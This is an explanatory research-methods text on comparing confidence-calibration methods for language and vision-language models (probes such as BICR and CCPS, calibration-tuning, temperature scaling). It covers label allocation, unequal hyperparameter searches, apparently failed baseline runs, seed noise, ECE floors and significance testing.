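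A hospital with 1,000 graded answers can use them all to certify a threshold, or it can adapt the probe by training a new one on half of them and certify the threshold with the other half. Across the five models, adaptation raised BICR's certified share of SLAKE answers from 6.8% to 37.6% and InternalInspector's from 7.7% to 18.4%. Using the first half for per-model Platt scaling instead raised BICR's share to only 15.0%. On PATH-VQA, thresholds alone certified no answers, but adapted BICR certified 11.4% with 2,500 labels.

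For a single model, the better use of the labels can depend on how many there are. The table shows the share of SLAKE answers that BICR certified, averaged over five random sets of labels:

| Labels | Qwen3-VL-8B: threshold only | Qwen3-VL-8B: adapted probe | InternVL3.5-14B: threshold only | InternVL3.5-14B: adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 250 | 29.5% | 0% | 3.6% | 11.3% |
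| 500 | 48.7% | 5.1% | 5.7% | 43.0% |
| 1,000 | 54.1% | 64.9% | 30.5% | 70.0% |

With 500 labels, Qwen3-VL-8B did far better with a threshold alone than with a new probe. The original probe already ranked its answers well, and splitting the labels left only 250 to train a new probe and 250 to certify it. InternVL3.5-14B gained from adaptation with the same number of labels because the original probe certified so few of its answers.

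A hospital could try both methods on the same labels and keep the better one. To preserve the guarantee, it would have to halve the permitted risk of failure for each method. A threshold that accepted no wrong answers would then need only 42 accepted answers instead of 39.

Much of what the adapted probe learned was which questions are hard. A simple classifier given only the question and its category had an AUROC of 0.786 on SLAKE, compared with 0.695 for the original BICR and 0.835 for the adapted version. Combined with the original BICR score, the classifier certified 29.2% of answers, against 37.6% for the adapted probe. Adaptation also didn't teach the probe to detect answers that didn't depend on the image. On GMAI-MMBench, some answers stayed the same when unrelated photos replaced the medical image, and only P(True) gave those answers significantly lower confidence.

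The SLAKE results apply to new questions about images already in the calibration set, because the benchmark has about 12 questions per image and was split by question. The right test for new images treats each image as one unit. In that test, BICR with a threshold alone certified nothing, and adapted BICR certified 30.6%.

At a stricter error limit of 10%, neither method certified a threshold for all five models together, and the best result for a single model was 26.9% of SLAKE answers. At 5%, neither method certified any threshold.

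Khanmohammadi and colleagues never retrained the answering models, so the results concern how to divide labels between a probe and a threshold. The results don't show whether calibration-tuning would make better use of the same labels. Calibration-tuning would also require dividing the labels, because the answers used for tuning can't also be used to certify the threshold.

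## How does unequal hyperparameter search distort the comparison?

The training resources described so far are for a single run, but researchers usually try several settings and keep the one that does best on validation data. A method tried with fifty settings will probably score better than an equally good method tried with one.

Suppose that the ECE of two methods depends on their settings in the same way. Over randomly chosen settings, it follows a bell curve with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The best result then improves with the number of attempts:

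| Attempts | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lowest ECE | 0.100 | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.055 |

A researcher who tries 50 settings for a new method and one for the baseline would report that the new method nearly halves the ECE. If the ECE differs between runs because of the settings, the improvement is real, but the baseline would have gained just as much from the same search. If it differs by chance, most of the improvement will disappear on new data.

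The methods also differ greatly in how much computing time each attempt takes. Ni and colleagues trained their probe in about 15 seconds once they had the graded answers, so 50 attempts would take about 13 minutes. Kapoor and colleagues' calibration-tuning takes 1 to 3 GPU-days per run, so 50 attempts would take 50 to 150 GPU-days. This makes it tempting to search the probe's settings thoroughly but run calibration-tuning only once, with its published settings.

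### A probe that pushes the hidden state

*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* compares calibration-tuning with a probe called CCPS. The idea behind CCPS is that if a model is sure of an answer, a limited change to its internal state shouldn't change that answer. It handles each token of the answer as follows:

1. Take the last-layer hidden state $H_0$ from which the model generated the token, and find the direction $d$, a vector of length 1, in which the token's probability falls fastest.
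2. Push the state in that direction in five equal steps, $H_s=H_0+4s\,d$ for $s=1$ to 5.
3. Compute the next-token probabilities at every step and summarize them, together with the original ones, in 75 numbers. One is the distance at which another token becomes the most probable.
4. Feed these numbers to a small trained network, which outputs the confidence score.

Suppose the model answers "B" to two questions, each with probability 0.9. CCPS can give the first answer more confidence if "B" is still the most probable token after all five steps on the first question but loses its lead at the second step on the other.

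The researchers trained all the fitted methods on the mix of question sets that Kapoor and colleagues used, and tested them on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. For every method, the main training stage ran for 10,000 steps with the same batch size, learning rate and weight decay. The learning rate came from Kapoor and colleagues, whose models had at most 13 billion parameters.

The researchers tuned CCPS's design but kept the baselines' published designs. For CCPS, they tried different numbers and sizes of layers and five activation functions, and they say they also optimized the size and number of the pushes. They don't report how many versions they tried. Using one learning rate for every method isn't equal treatment either, because a rate that suits CCPS's network of 9,542 parameters may not suit an adapter with 10.5 million.

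The table compares the two methods on both versions of MMLU:

| Answering model | Multiple choice, ECE: calibration-tuning | Multiple choice, ECE: CCPS | Multiple choice, AUROC: calibration-tuning | Multiple choice, AUROC: CCPS | Open-ended, AUROC: calibration-tuning | Open-ended, AUROC: CCPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.065 | 0.628 | 0.771 | 0.709 | 0.693 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.121 | 0.063 | 0.648 | 0.816 | 0.693 | 0.666 |
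| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.082 | 0.058 | 0.565 | 0.833 | 0.682 | 0.714 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.452 | 0.063 | 0.516 | 0.828 | 0.563 | 0.664 |

### A run that probably failed

The multiple-choice result for calibration-tuning on Qwen2.5-32B looks like a failed run. Without the tuning, the same model's P(True) had an ECE of 0.440 and an AUROC of 0.521, so 10,000 training steps produced no visible improvement. The model answered 84% of the questions correctly in the training data and 82% in the test. If it had only learned to give every answer a score of 0.84, its ECE would have been far lower.

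The paper's accuracy figures support the same conclusion, but its appendix describes them incorrectly. It defines accuracy as the share of questions that the answering model gets right. None of the probes or self-assessments changes the model's answers, yet the figures for Qwen2.5-32B range from 37.2% with calibration-tuning to 84.1% with CCPS. These figures almost certainly show how often the confidence score correctly predicts whether an answer is right, counting a score above 0.5 as a prediction that it is. Khanmohammadi and colleagues, mostly the same researchers, define accuracy this way in their later work on BICR.

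On that reading, one can estimate what the tuned model did. Let $f$ be the share of answers that it scored above 0.5. Its AUROC was close to 0.5, so its scores had almost nothing to do with correctness, and

$$0.818f+0.182(1-f)=0.372,$$

which gives $f=0.30$. The model rated about 70% of its own answers as probably wrong, after training on examples of which 84% carried the label "right".

The abstract reports that CCPS increases accuracy by 5 percentage points over the strongest earlier method. This means that CCPS better predicts whether the model's answers are right, not that it helps the model answer more questions correctly. Its advantage over making the same prediction for every answer is sometimes small or absent. Predicting that every multiple-choice answer from Qwen2.5-32B is right would score about 82%, compared with 84.1% for CCPS. Llama-3.1-8B answered 30% of open-ended questions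 correctly, so predicting that every answer is wrong would score about 70%, compared with 69.5% for CCPS.

The failed run doesn't show whether calibration-tuning can work on Qwen2.5-32B, or whether it would have matched CCPS with better settings. The learning rate may have been wrong for a model of this size, but a software error, such as an adapter that never loaded, could have produced the same figures. Either problem should have been visible on the 2,000 validation answers.

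Leaving the run out shrinks CCPS's lead in average multiple-choice ECE from 0.13 to 0.04. Over all four models, calibration-tuning averages 0.19 and CCPS 0.06, but over the three remaining models calibration-tuning averages 0.10. CCPS's lead in multiple-choice AUROC is large for every model, so one bad run can't explain it. On open-ended questions, the two methods are effectively tied in average AUROC over the three remaining models, with 0.695 for calibration-tuning and 0.691 for CCPS.

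### Other baselines that look wrong

The older probes in the same comparison did no better than chance. The researchers ran SAPLMA on three layers of four models in three tests, and all 36 AUROCs were between 0.493 and 0.506. P(IK), here a linear probe, had an AUROC of 0.50 on multiple-choice MMLU for three of the four models.

The P(IK) result is hard to believe. A multiple-choice answer is a single token, so P(IK) reads the same hidden state that CCPS perturbs. CCPS's 75 numbers depend only on that state, the chosen token and the model's fixed output layer, so they can't add information, though they may make it easier to learn from. Kapoor and colleagues found that a probe on the last layer beat the training-free estimators on multiple-choice MMLU. The most likely explanation is that the older probes didn't train properly with the shared settings.

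The order reversed in the later tests by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, which used questions about images. With published settings for both methods, SAPLMA had an average AUROC of 0.729 and CCPS had 0.631. On Qwen3-VL-8B, CCPS got 0.449, worse than guessing. The models and questions were different, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the settings, but it shows that neither ranking holds in general.

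LitCab, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, attaches a trained linear layer to the last hidden state of a frozen model. This layer raises or lowers the logit of every token in the vocabulary, and for Llama-3.1-8B it has 525 million parameters. It is trained to score the right answer to each question above several wrong ones. The confidence score is the length-normalized probability of the answer after the adjustment.

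*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* reports that LitCab had an ECE of 0.456 on Qwen2.5-14B and 0.432 on Qwen2.5-32B for multiple-choice MMLU, with Brier scores of 0.200 and 0.159. These figures can't both be right. Within each bin, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy is never larger than the average squared error, and it follows that

$$\mathrm{ECE}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{BS}}.$$

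ECE can't exceed the square root of the Brier score when both are computed from the same scores. The square roots here are 0.447 and 0.399, and both ECEs are higher. The reported figures are averages over subjects, but averaging can't cause this. Either one of the measures is wrong or the two were computed from different scores, so these figures can't support the paper's claim that LitCab is poorly calibrated on Qwen models.

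### How one loss weight can decide the result

A method's own settings can affect the comparison as much as its baselines' settings. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, found that when a model is fine-tuned for a particular task, examples it already knows make it overconfident. When they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on such examples from OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy stopped rising after about 200 steps, but confidence kept growing. The ECE of ordinary fine-tuning therefore depends on when training stops, and a baseline trained for too long looks worse than it needs to.

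Their method, CogCalib, restrains confidence only on the known examples. Its loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}+I\,\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{cal}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the right answer and $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{cal}}$ penalizes extreme confidence. $I$ is 1 if the model already gives the right answer a high enough probability and 0 otherwise. The researchers update the cut-off during training, using a separate set of graded answers.

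The weight $\alpha$ largely determines how confident the model becomes. One of the penalties they use is label smoothing, which can take the form of the average of $-\ln p$ over all $K$ options. If the model fits the known examples as well as this loss allows, it gives the right option a probability of

$$p=\frac{1+\alpha/K}{1+\alpha}.$$

Suppose there are four options, and the model has the same confidence on new questions, of which it gets 85% right:

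| Weight $\alpha$ | Confidence | ECE on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.225 |

If a temperature-scaled baseline had an ECE of 0.05 on these questions, the method would beat it with a weight of 0.25 but do worse with the other three weights. A real model's confidence varies between questions, but the weight still has to match an accuracy that can only be measured with graded answers.

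On multiple-choice tasks, CogCalib lowered Llama3-8B's average ECE by 65% compared with ordinary fine-tuning and by 56% compared with temperature scaling. These percentages imply that temperature scaling removed only about a fifth of the fine-tuned model's ECE. That is a small reduction for a temperature fitted on validation data. In Luo and colleagues' tests on MMLU, temperatures fitted to graded answers removed most of the error. A better correction might have narrowed CogCalib's lead.

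Wang and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of deleting some of the known examples before training. Deleting 25% of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, but worsened it on OpenBookQA. A setting chosen on one dataset can therefore worsen calibration on another.

### What an equal search would cost

The search for BICR, the probe that Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained with blacked-out images, was much more thorough. For every answering model, they ran 50 trials with each of five seeds. Each trial used a different combination of layers, dropout, learning rate, weight decay and loss settings. A program called Optuna chose new combinations in light of earlier results and stopped weak trials early. The researchers kept the trial with the highest value of

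$$0.6\times\mathrm{AUROC}+0.4\times(1-\mathrm{ECE})$$

on validation data, so an AUROC of 0.80 with an ECE of 0.10 would give 0.84.

P(I Know) was the only trained baseline with an equal hyperparameter search, and even in that comparison, part of BICR's lead may come from the search. Without its two additional loss terms, BICR is the same kind of probe as P(I Know), with the same loss and hidden states, yet its average AUROC was 0.753 and P(I Know)'s was 0.766. The difference of 0.013 must come from the chosen settings or from chance, and it is more than half of the full BICR's lead of 0.021.

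BICR's baselines include no method that retrains the answering model. The paper describes two, VL-Calibration and CSP, but gives no explicit reason for leaving them out where it lists its baselines. Cost may have played a part. Fifty trials for each of five seeds make 250 runs per answering model:

| Method | One run | 250 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues' probe | 15 seconds on one GPU | About 1 GPU-hour |
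| ConfTuner | 4 minutes on four GPUs | 2.8 GPU-days |
| Kapoor and colleagues' calibration-tuning | 1 to 3 GPU-days | 250 to 750 GPU-days |

These figures exclude the time to generate the training answers, and stopping weak runs early would lower them. For BICR's five answering models, the figure in the last row would be 1,250 to 3,750 GPU-days. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* gives a higher figure for one calibration-tuning run, about four GPU-days on an older V100 chip.

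Limited compute is a good reason not to repeat the full search for the 2024 recipe with every seed, but it doesn't justify skipping the search. A researcher could run the search with one seed and then repeat only the best settings with four others. With 50 trials, that takes 54 runs instead of 250. With ten trials, it takes 14 runs, or 14 to 42 GPU-days. For a method that needs as little compute as ConfTuner, even the full search is feasible.

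### Search without training, and without labels

Training-free estimators also have settings to search, such as the prompt and the sampling temperature. A researcher who tries several prompts and reports only the best has done a hyperparameter search, just like one who tunes a learning rate. A setting can affect the results more than the choice of method does, as the dropout rate did in Ma and colleagues' tests.

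Some of these searches need almost no extra compute. Once a model has given 50 answers to each question, a researcher can test any smaller sample count on a subset of them. But testing a new prompt or sampling temperature requires new answers. Testing five prompts at ten temperatures on 2,000 questions, with ten samples each, requires a million answers. At one GPU-second per answer, that takes about 12 GPU-days, the compute for four to twelve runs of Kapoor and colleagues' recipe.

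Test-time prompt tuning, which adapts CLIP to one unlabeled image at a time, poses a different problem. The method has settings to choose but no graded answers to choose them with. In C-TPT, Yoon and colleagues had to set the weight $\lambda$ of the term that spreads out the labels' text vectors and choose a starting prompt, "a photo of a". If a researcher picks such settings by their results on labeled test images, the reported ECE is too low.

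One solution is to choose the settings on a single labeled dataset and keep them for all the others. Another is to choose them with a measure that needs no labels. The spread of the text vectors could be such a measure, but Yoon and colleagues linked it to a lower ECE only among prompts whose accuracy was within 3% of the best, and finding those prompts requires labels. A third option is to average over several prompts instead of choosing one. Yoon and colleagues also tried this, with four wordings.

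### Making the comparison fair

The most direct remedy is to give every method the same search budget, measured in either trials or computation. With equal trials, a computationally intensive method gets far more computation, while with equal computation, a probe might get thousands of trials for every run of calibration-tuning. The number of hyperparameters also matters, since 50 trials cover BICR's eight less thoroughly than P(I Know)'s five.

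Plotting the result against the budget avoids having to pick one budget. After $N$ trials, one can calculate the expected result of a shorter search without running anything new. If a search consists of $n$ of these trials, drawn at random, the chance that the $i$-th best trial overall is the best one drawn is

$$\binom{N-i}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

Suppose method A has ECEs of 0.05, 0.06, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.20 in five trials, and method B has 0.07, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.09. With two trials, A's best one appears in 40% of all pairs, its second best is the better of the pair in 30%, and so on. This gives an expected ECE of 0.070. The full calculation is:

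| Trials | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.106 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.070 | 0.076 |
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.070 |

B is better with one trial, and A is better with two or more. If A were a calibration-tuning method and B a probe, the horizontal axis should show GPU-hours, which would move A's curve far to the right. A real comparison should select the best trial on validation data and plot its ECE on test data.

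Researchers should also choose the measure for selecting the best trial before the search begins. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did this with their weighted sum, which they applied to every trained method. The CCPS paper describes a search for the lowest validation loss but also calls the chosen design the best balance of several measures, which leaves room for judgment after seeing the results.

Berta and colleagues note that papers can reach contradictory conclusions about the same post-hoc correction, partly because they use different implementations and measures. Their own benchmark used a common implementation of every method, fixed hyperparameters, and a single ranking measure, the improvement in the Brier score. Fixing the hyperparameters gives every method an equal search budget of almost zero, which favors methods with good default settings. Their own method, structured matrix scaling,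 came first among the corrections for more than two classes. They had already tested it on data from TabRepo, one of the benchmark's sources, so its defaults may have benefited from an earlier search. But it also came first on images, which TabRepo doesn't contain. Their ranking measure carries over to language models only if the methods leave the answers unchanged, since the Brier score also rewards higher accuracy.

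Every method should get a post-hoc correction, fitted on the same number of held-out graded answers. Kapoor and colleagues did this for their baselines, but Damani and colleagues didn't for theirs in the RLCR experiments. The correction must also be able to fix the error. In the CCPS comparison, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of P(True) on Qwen2.5-32B only from 0.440 to 0.371, because the model scored most of its answers below 0.5 and temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5. Even an infinite temperature, which would set every score to 0.5, would leave an ECE of about 0.32. Platt scaling should have removed most of the error. It would have done the same for the failed calibration-tuning run, but the AUROC would have stayed at 0.516.

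## How much of a reported difference is noise?

Even when two methods get the same search and the same correction, one can score better by chance because of the training seed, the random sampling of answers, or the choice of test questions.

Training a probe or an adapter again with a new seed changes the confidence scores. Scores that depend on randomly sampled answers also vary from run to run. The likelihood of an answer from greedy decoding has neither source of noise, because it involves no training and the model always takes the most probable token. But every method has test-set noise, since different questions would give a different result.

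| Score | Changes with the training seed? | Changes with new samples? | Test-set noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood or P(True) of a greedy answer | No | No | Yes |
| Agreement among samples | No | Yes | Yes |
| Temperature, Platt or isotonic correction | No | Only if the raw score does | Yes |
| Probe with a small neural network | Yes | Only if the answers are sampled | Yes |
| Calibration-tuned model | Yes | Only if it samples its answer or its stated number | Yes |

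A fitted correction also depends on which graded answers are in the calibration set.

Sampling noise can make a good score look miscalibrated. Suppose that, for every question, a model would give one particular answer in 70% of unlimited samples, and that these answers are right 70% of the time. Agreement measured over all those samples would be perfectly calibrated. With ten samples, agreement has a standard deviation of 0.145, so scores of 0.5 and 0.9 are common, but answers with those scores are still right 70% of the time. The ECE is then about 0.11, however many questions the test contains. Only taking more samples per question reduces it, and with 50 samples it is about 0.05.

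### The ECE of a perfectly calibrated model

Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite test. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions, with 100 answers at each of the confidence levels 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. At 0.55, about 55 answers should be right, but the number varies with a standard deviation of 5 and misses 55 by about 4 on average. That makes a gap of 0.04. At 0.95, the average gap is 0.017. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so a bin with too many right answers can't offset one with too few. The expected ECE is

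$$\frac1{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\sqrt{\frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{100}}\approx 0.032,$$

where $p_m$ is the confidence in bin $m$ and $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$ converts a standard deviation into an average absolute gap. The result also varies from test to test, by about 0.008. Two perfectly calibrated models could easily have ECEs of 0.025 and 0.04.

This floor shrinks with the square root of the number of answers:

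| Test answers, spread evenly over ten bins | 60 | 300 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE of a perfectly calibrated model | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The floor is lower when the scores fall into few bins. Wu and colleagues' corrected scores for Llama-3.3-70B were nearly constant at about 0.19. With all 1,000 answers in one bin, the floor is 0.010, so their measured ECE of 0.015 is hard to distinguish from perfect calibration.

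Jin and colleagues tested CALM on 300 TriviaQA questions, where the average ECE was 0.067 with the method and 0.085 without it. Neither is far above the table's floor of 0.06, although the true floor depends on how the scores were spread. Noise is a bigger problem in one of the seven datasets that Khanmohammadi and colleagues used to test BICR, because it has only 60 questions. They report that BICR's lead in ECE over the other trained methods grows when every dataset counts equally, but that average gives the 60 questions as much weight as the 12,568 in the largest dataset.

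This bias is much smaller for badly calibrated models. If accuracy is 0.2 below confidence in every bin, chance widens some gaps and narrows others, and the average stays near 0.2. So small ECEs are the least trustworthy. The Brier score doesn't have this bias, because it is a plain average over answers.

For any set of scores, a researcher can simulate the expected calibration error (ECE) that chance alone would produce if the scores were perfectly calibrated. The researcher treats each score as the true probability of a right answer, draws "right" or "wrong" at random with that probability, computes the ECE, and repeats this a thousand times. If the reported ECE lies within the simulated range, the test provides no evidence of miscalibration.

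### The best of five runs

Reporting only the best of five seeds flatters a method, just as a longer search does. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}5x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^4\,dx\approx 1.16$$

standard deviations better than the mean, where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the probability of a value below $x$. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the lowest of five ECEs is about 0.035 below the method's own average. For the best of three runs, the factor is 0.85.

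Unlike a good learning rate, a lucky seed doesn't help in a new run. A developer can still train five adapters and deploy the one that does best on validation data, but for a fair comparison, every competing method would then need five attempts too.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose two methods truly differ by 0.02 in ECE, and each has a standard deviation of 0.03 between seeds. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of runs per method is

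$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times 0.03^2\times 7.84}{0.02^2}\approx 35.3,$$

so about 36. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ the true difference, while 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 the power. For a difference of 0.01, the number is about four times as large. With three runs per method, the formula requires a true difference of about 0.07, and even that is optimistic, since three runs give a poor estimate of the spread.

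Thirty-six runs of Ni and colleagues' probe take nine minutes once the graded answers exist. Thirty-six runs of Kapoor and colleagues' calibration-tuning take 36 to 108 GPU-days. Comparing a trained method with a greedy likelihood score takes only 18 runs of the trained method, because the greedy score doesn't vary between seeds and the factor of 2 disappears.

### How much do results vary between seeds?

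Jin and colleagues retrained CALM, which raises the entropy of a model's answers, with three seeds and the same settings. The training data was Alpaca and the test was multiple-choice. The last column is a 95% confidence interval for the mean, calculated from the published figures and cut off at zero:

| Model | ECE: uncorrected | ECE: main CALM run | Mean of three seeds | Standard deviation | 95% interval for the mean |
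|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.105 | 0.110 | 0.085 | 0 to 0.32 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.035 to 0.045 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.084 to 0.094 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.082 | 0.149 | 0.121 | 0 to 0.45 |

On Vicuna and OLMo, the improvement is far larger than the variation between seeds. On Llama-3.1 and Mistral, the intervals include the uncorrected ECE, so three seeds don't establish that CALM helps on average. Given Mistral's mean and standard deviation, at least one of its three ECEs must have been above 0.21. Values of 0.08, 0.08 and 0.29, for example, would match both almost exactly. Llama-3.1's average accuracy was also lower, at 61.9% compared with 64.5% in the main run.

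All four means are higher than the main run's ECE. The main run may have been partly lucky, since the researchers picked it from a grid of learning rates for its low ECE. They repeated only CALM, so the table doesn't show how much the competing training methods vary.

The standard deviation of 0.002 for Vicuna leaves out test-set noise, because all three runs answered the same questions. For a mean over $S$ seeds, the total variance is roughly

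$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S}+\sigma_{\text{test}}^2,$$

and more seeds reduce only the first term. With about 2,000 questions and an accuracy of 45%, $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ is about 0.01 for an overconfident model, while CALM's gain on Vicuna is 0.018. Part of this noise cancels because the uncorrected model answered the same questions.

Medical image classifiers also differ greatly in how much their ECE varies between seeds. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for CLIP and similar models with three seeds, keeping the data splits and settings fixed. On photographs of the retina, the standard deviation of ECE was 0.25 percentage points for BioMedCLIP, 0.49 for one version of CLIP and 2.49 for MedCLIP.

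They also propose a training penalty, Multi-Class Margin (MCM), which widens the gap between the right label's logit and the others. On the retina images, it lowered MedCLIP's ECE from 0.067 to 0.049 and BioMedCLIP's from 0.039 to 0.028. If results with MCM vary between seeds as much as those with plain prompt tuning, the standard error of the difference between two three-seed means is about 0.020 for MedCLIP and 0.002 for BioMedCLIP. MedCLIP's drop of 0.018 could then be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain BioMedCLIP's drop of 0.011.

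Other charts in *MVC-Bench* show standard deviations of ECE across datasets instead of seeds. One compares prompt-tuning methods and another compares prompt wordings. A long error bar here means that ECE varies between datasets, and it doesn't show whether a second run would change the result.

The units used to report noise can also mislead. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) report variances, which are squared standard deviations. They tuned CLIP with three seeds and tested it on new classes from nine datasets. For CoCoOp, a method that adapts the prompt to each image, the average variance of ECE was 2.53 squared percentage points, or a standard deviation of about 0.016 on a 0-to-1 scale. Their own method adds penalties that steady the logit margins and keep the average and spread of the labels' text vectors close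 to those of untuned CLIP. With these penalties, the variance was 0.55, or a standard deviation of 0.007. For KgCoOp, the variance fell from 0.58 to 0.21, which lowers the standard deviation from 0.008 to 0.005.

The highest variance on a single dataset was 8.82, for CoCoOp on photos of flowers. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.030, the value used in the power calculation above. The penalties lowered the ECE on flowers from 0.092 to 0.064, a drop of only about 1.6 standard errors. The average ECE across datasets fell from 0.056 to 0.039, which is about five standard errors if seed noise is independent across datasets.

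A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very uncertain. If the results follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true value is about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate. With ten runs, it is 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. A low variance across three seeds on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method is stable.

### When some runs fail

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, with five seeds on 13 tasks. They mostly measured accuracy, not calibration. They report the spread across seeds as a variance, but their formula takes a square root, so the figures are standard deviations. These ranged from 0.07 percentage points on a large set of question pairs to 18.22 on one version of RTE, a two-choice test of whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on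 that version averaged 69.6%, so with that spread at least one run must have scored below about 56%, close to guessing.

Individual predictions can also change between runs while the average stays stable. On the yes-or-no test BoolQ, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points across runs, but pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 5% of the questions. Likewise, two calibration-tuned models could have the same ECE but give the same answer very different confidence scores.

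Failed runs may also explain an unusually high Brier score in the BICR study, where Khanmohammadi and colleagues report means over five seeds. CCPS, the probe that pushes the hidden state, averaged 0.456 on Qwen3-VL-8B but between 0.220 and 0.238 on the other four models. A constant confidence of 0.5 would get 0.25.

The average ECE of CCPS on Qwen3-VL-8B was 0.287. If every gap between confidence and accuracy had been that size, the average squared gap would be 0.08, and the Brier score could be at most about 0.33. The reported Brier score was higher, so some gaps must have been much larger. One or two badly failed runs could explain this, but so could large differences between bins within each run. Leaving out Qwen3-VL-8B raises CCPS's average AUROC from 0.631 to 0.676, still far below the 0.764 of P(I Know) on the same four models, so the ranking of the two methods doesn't depend on Qwen3-VL-8B.

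In that study, a spread over seeds would also measure different things for different methods. For BICR and P(I Know), it would include chance variation from running a separate search for each seed, but for CCPS it wouldn't.

### Comparing methods on the same questions

When two methods score the same answers, an unusually hard set of questions affects both. A paired test uses this by looking at the difference on each answer. If the Brier penalties of both methods have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the difference over $N$ answers is

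$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{N}}.$$

With $\sigma=0.25$ and 1,000 answers, the standard error of the difference is 0.011 for separate test sets, where $\rho=0$, and 0.0035 for shared answers with $\rho=0.9$. A difference of 0.01 is therefore less than one standard error in the first case and almost three in the second.

Seeds can also be paired by giving every method the same starting point and question order, as Wang, Hofweber and colleagues did. If this produces a correlation of 0.5 between the methods' results, the number of runs needed per method falls from 36 to 18.

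ECE is not an average over answers, so it needs a different procedure, the bootstrap:

1. Draw as many questions as the test contains, at random and with repeats allowed.
2. Compute both methods' ECE on this draw and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

If the test includes several answers to each question, the draw has to take whole questions with all their answers. Suppose a researcher grades ten answers to each of 500 questions, and the results for the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The 5,000 answers then contain only as much information as

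$$\frac{5{,}000}{1+(10-1)\times 0.5}\approx 909$$

independent ones. An interval that ignores this is less than half as wide as it should be. The same applies to several questions about one image, or to five training runs on one test set.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues used paired tests and a bootstrap that accounts for clusters. BICR's lead in AUROC over all four trained baselines was statistically significant with and without the adjustment for clusters. Its lead in calibration was significant over three of them but not over InternalInspector.

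A paired test can also compare methods across models and datasets. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size and checks whether the ranks in favor of one method add up to more than chance would explain. Sharifdeen and colleagues applied it to MCM in 12 combinations of model and image type. They report p-values of 0.021 and 0.0005 against two methods that keep the logits close to those of the untuned model. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the methods were equally good. Recalculating the 0.021 from their published averages shows that it is one-sided, so it counts only results in MCM's favor. The two-sided value, which counts results in either direction, is 0.042.

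The paper's main text gives no p-value for the comparison between MCM and plain prompt tuning. MCM had the lower ECE in 10 of the 12 cases, but its two losses were among the three largest differences. The same test on the published averages gives p-values of 0.09 (one-sided) and 0.18 (two-sided). Eight of the 12 cases use the same retina images, so they are not independent, and the evidence is probably weaker than these p-values indicate.

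### Reporting every run

Listing the result of every run avoids much of this uncertainty. A mean of 0.149 for Mistral could come from three mediocre runs or from two good ones and a failure. A developer can train again if failures are rare and easy to spot on validation data, but that won't help if every run is mediocre.

The list should include failed runs, and researchers should decide how many seeds to use before they see any results. Otherwise they can stop after a lucky run or drop an unlucky one as a technical error. If they do exclude failures, they should use a rule based on validation data and apply the same rule to every method.

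Pooling the answers from several runs before computing the ECE also hides the spread between runs, because an overconfident run can offset an underconfident one. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report an ECE of 0.071 for BICR when they average the separate ECEs over models and seeds, but 0.056 when they pool all the answers. A user gets scores from one trained probe on one model, so the average is closer to what they should expect.
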